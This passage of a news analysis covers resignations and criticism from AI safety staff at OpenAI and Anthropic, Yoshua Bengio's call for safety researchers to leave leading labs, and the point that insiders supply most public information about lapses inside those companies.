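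These statements support both sides. They confirm, from inside the Western developer with the best reputation, that competition overrides care. They also show two senior employees speaking against their employer's interests, under their own names, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI looks worse in this respect after its October dismissals. Digital Market Reports wrote that month that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

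Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. He wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. He was about to join METR.

On 8 October Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He accepts that people inside have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their work is not slowing the race enough, and that neither the United States nor China, nor any company, is ready to build such systems safely. He has an interest here, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI that wants to recruit the same people.

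If many of them take his advice, the companies may become what he accuses them of being. The staff who worry most about safety run the tests, write the model cards and alert reporters when something goes wrong. Without them, the public would lose most of its information about lapses inside the companies, unless those who leave can check the companies from outside, as Benton did, with enough access to see what they are doing.
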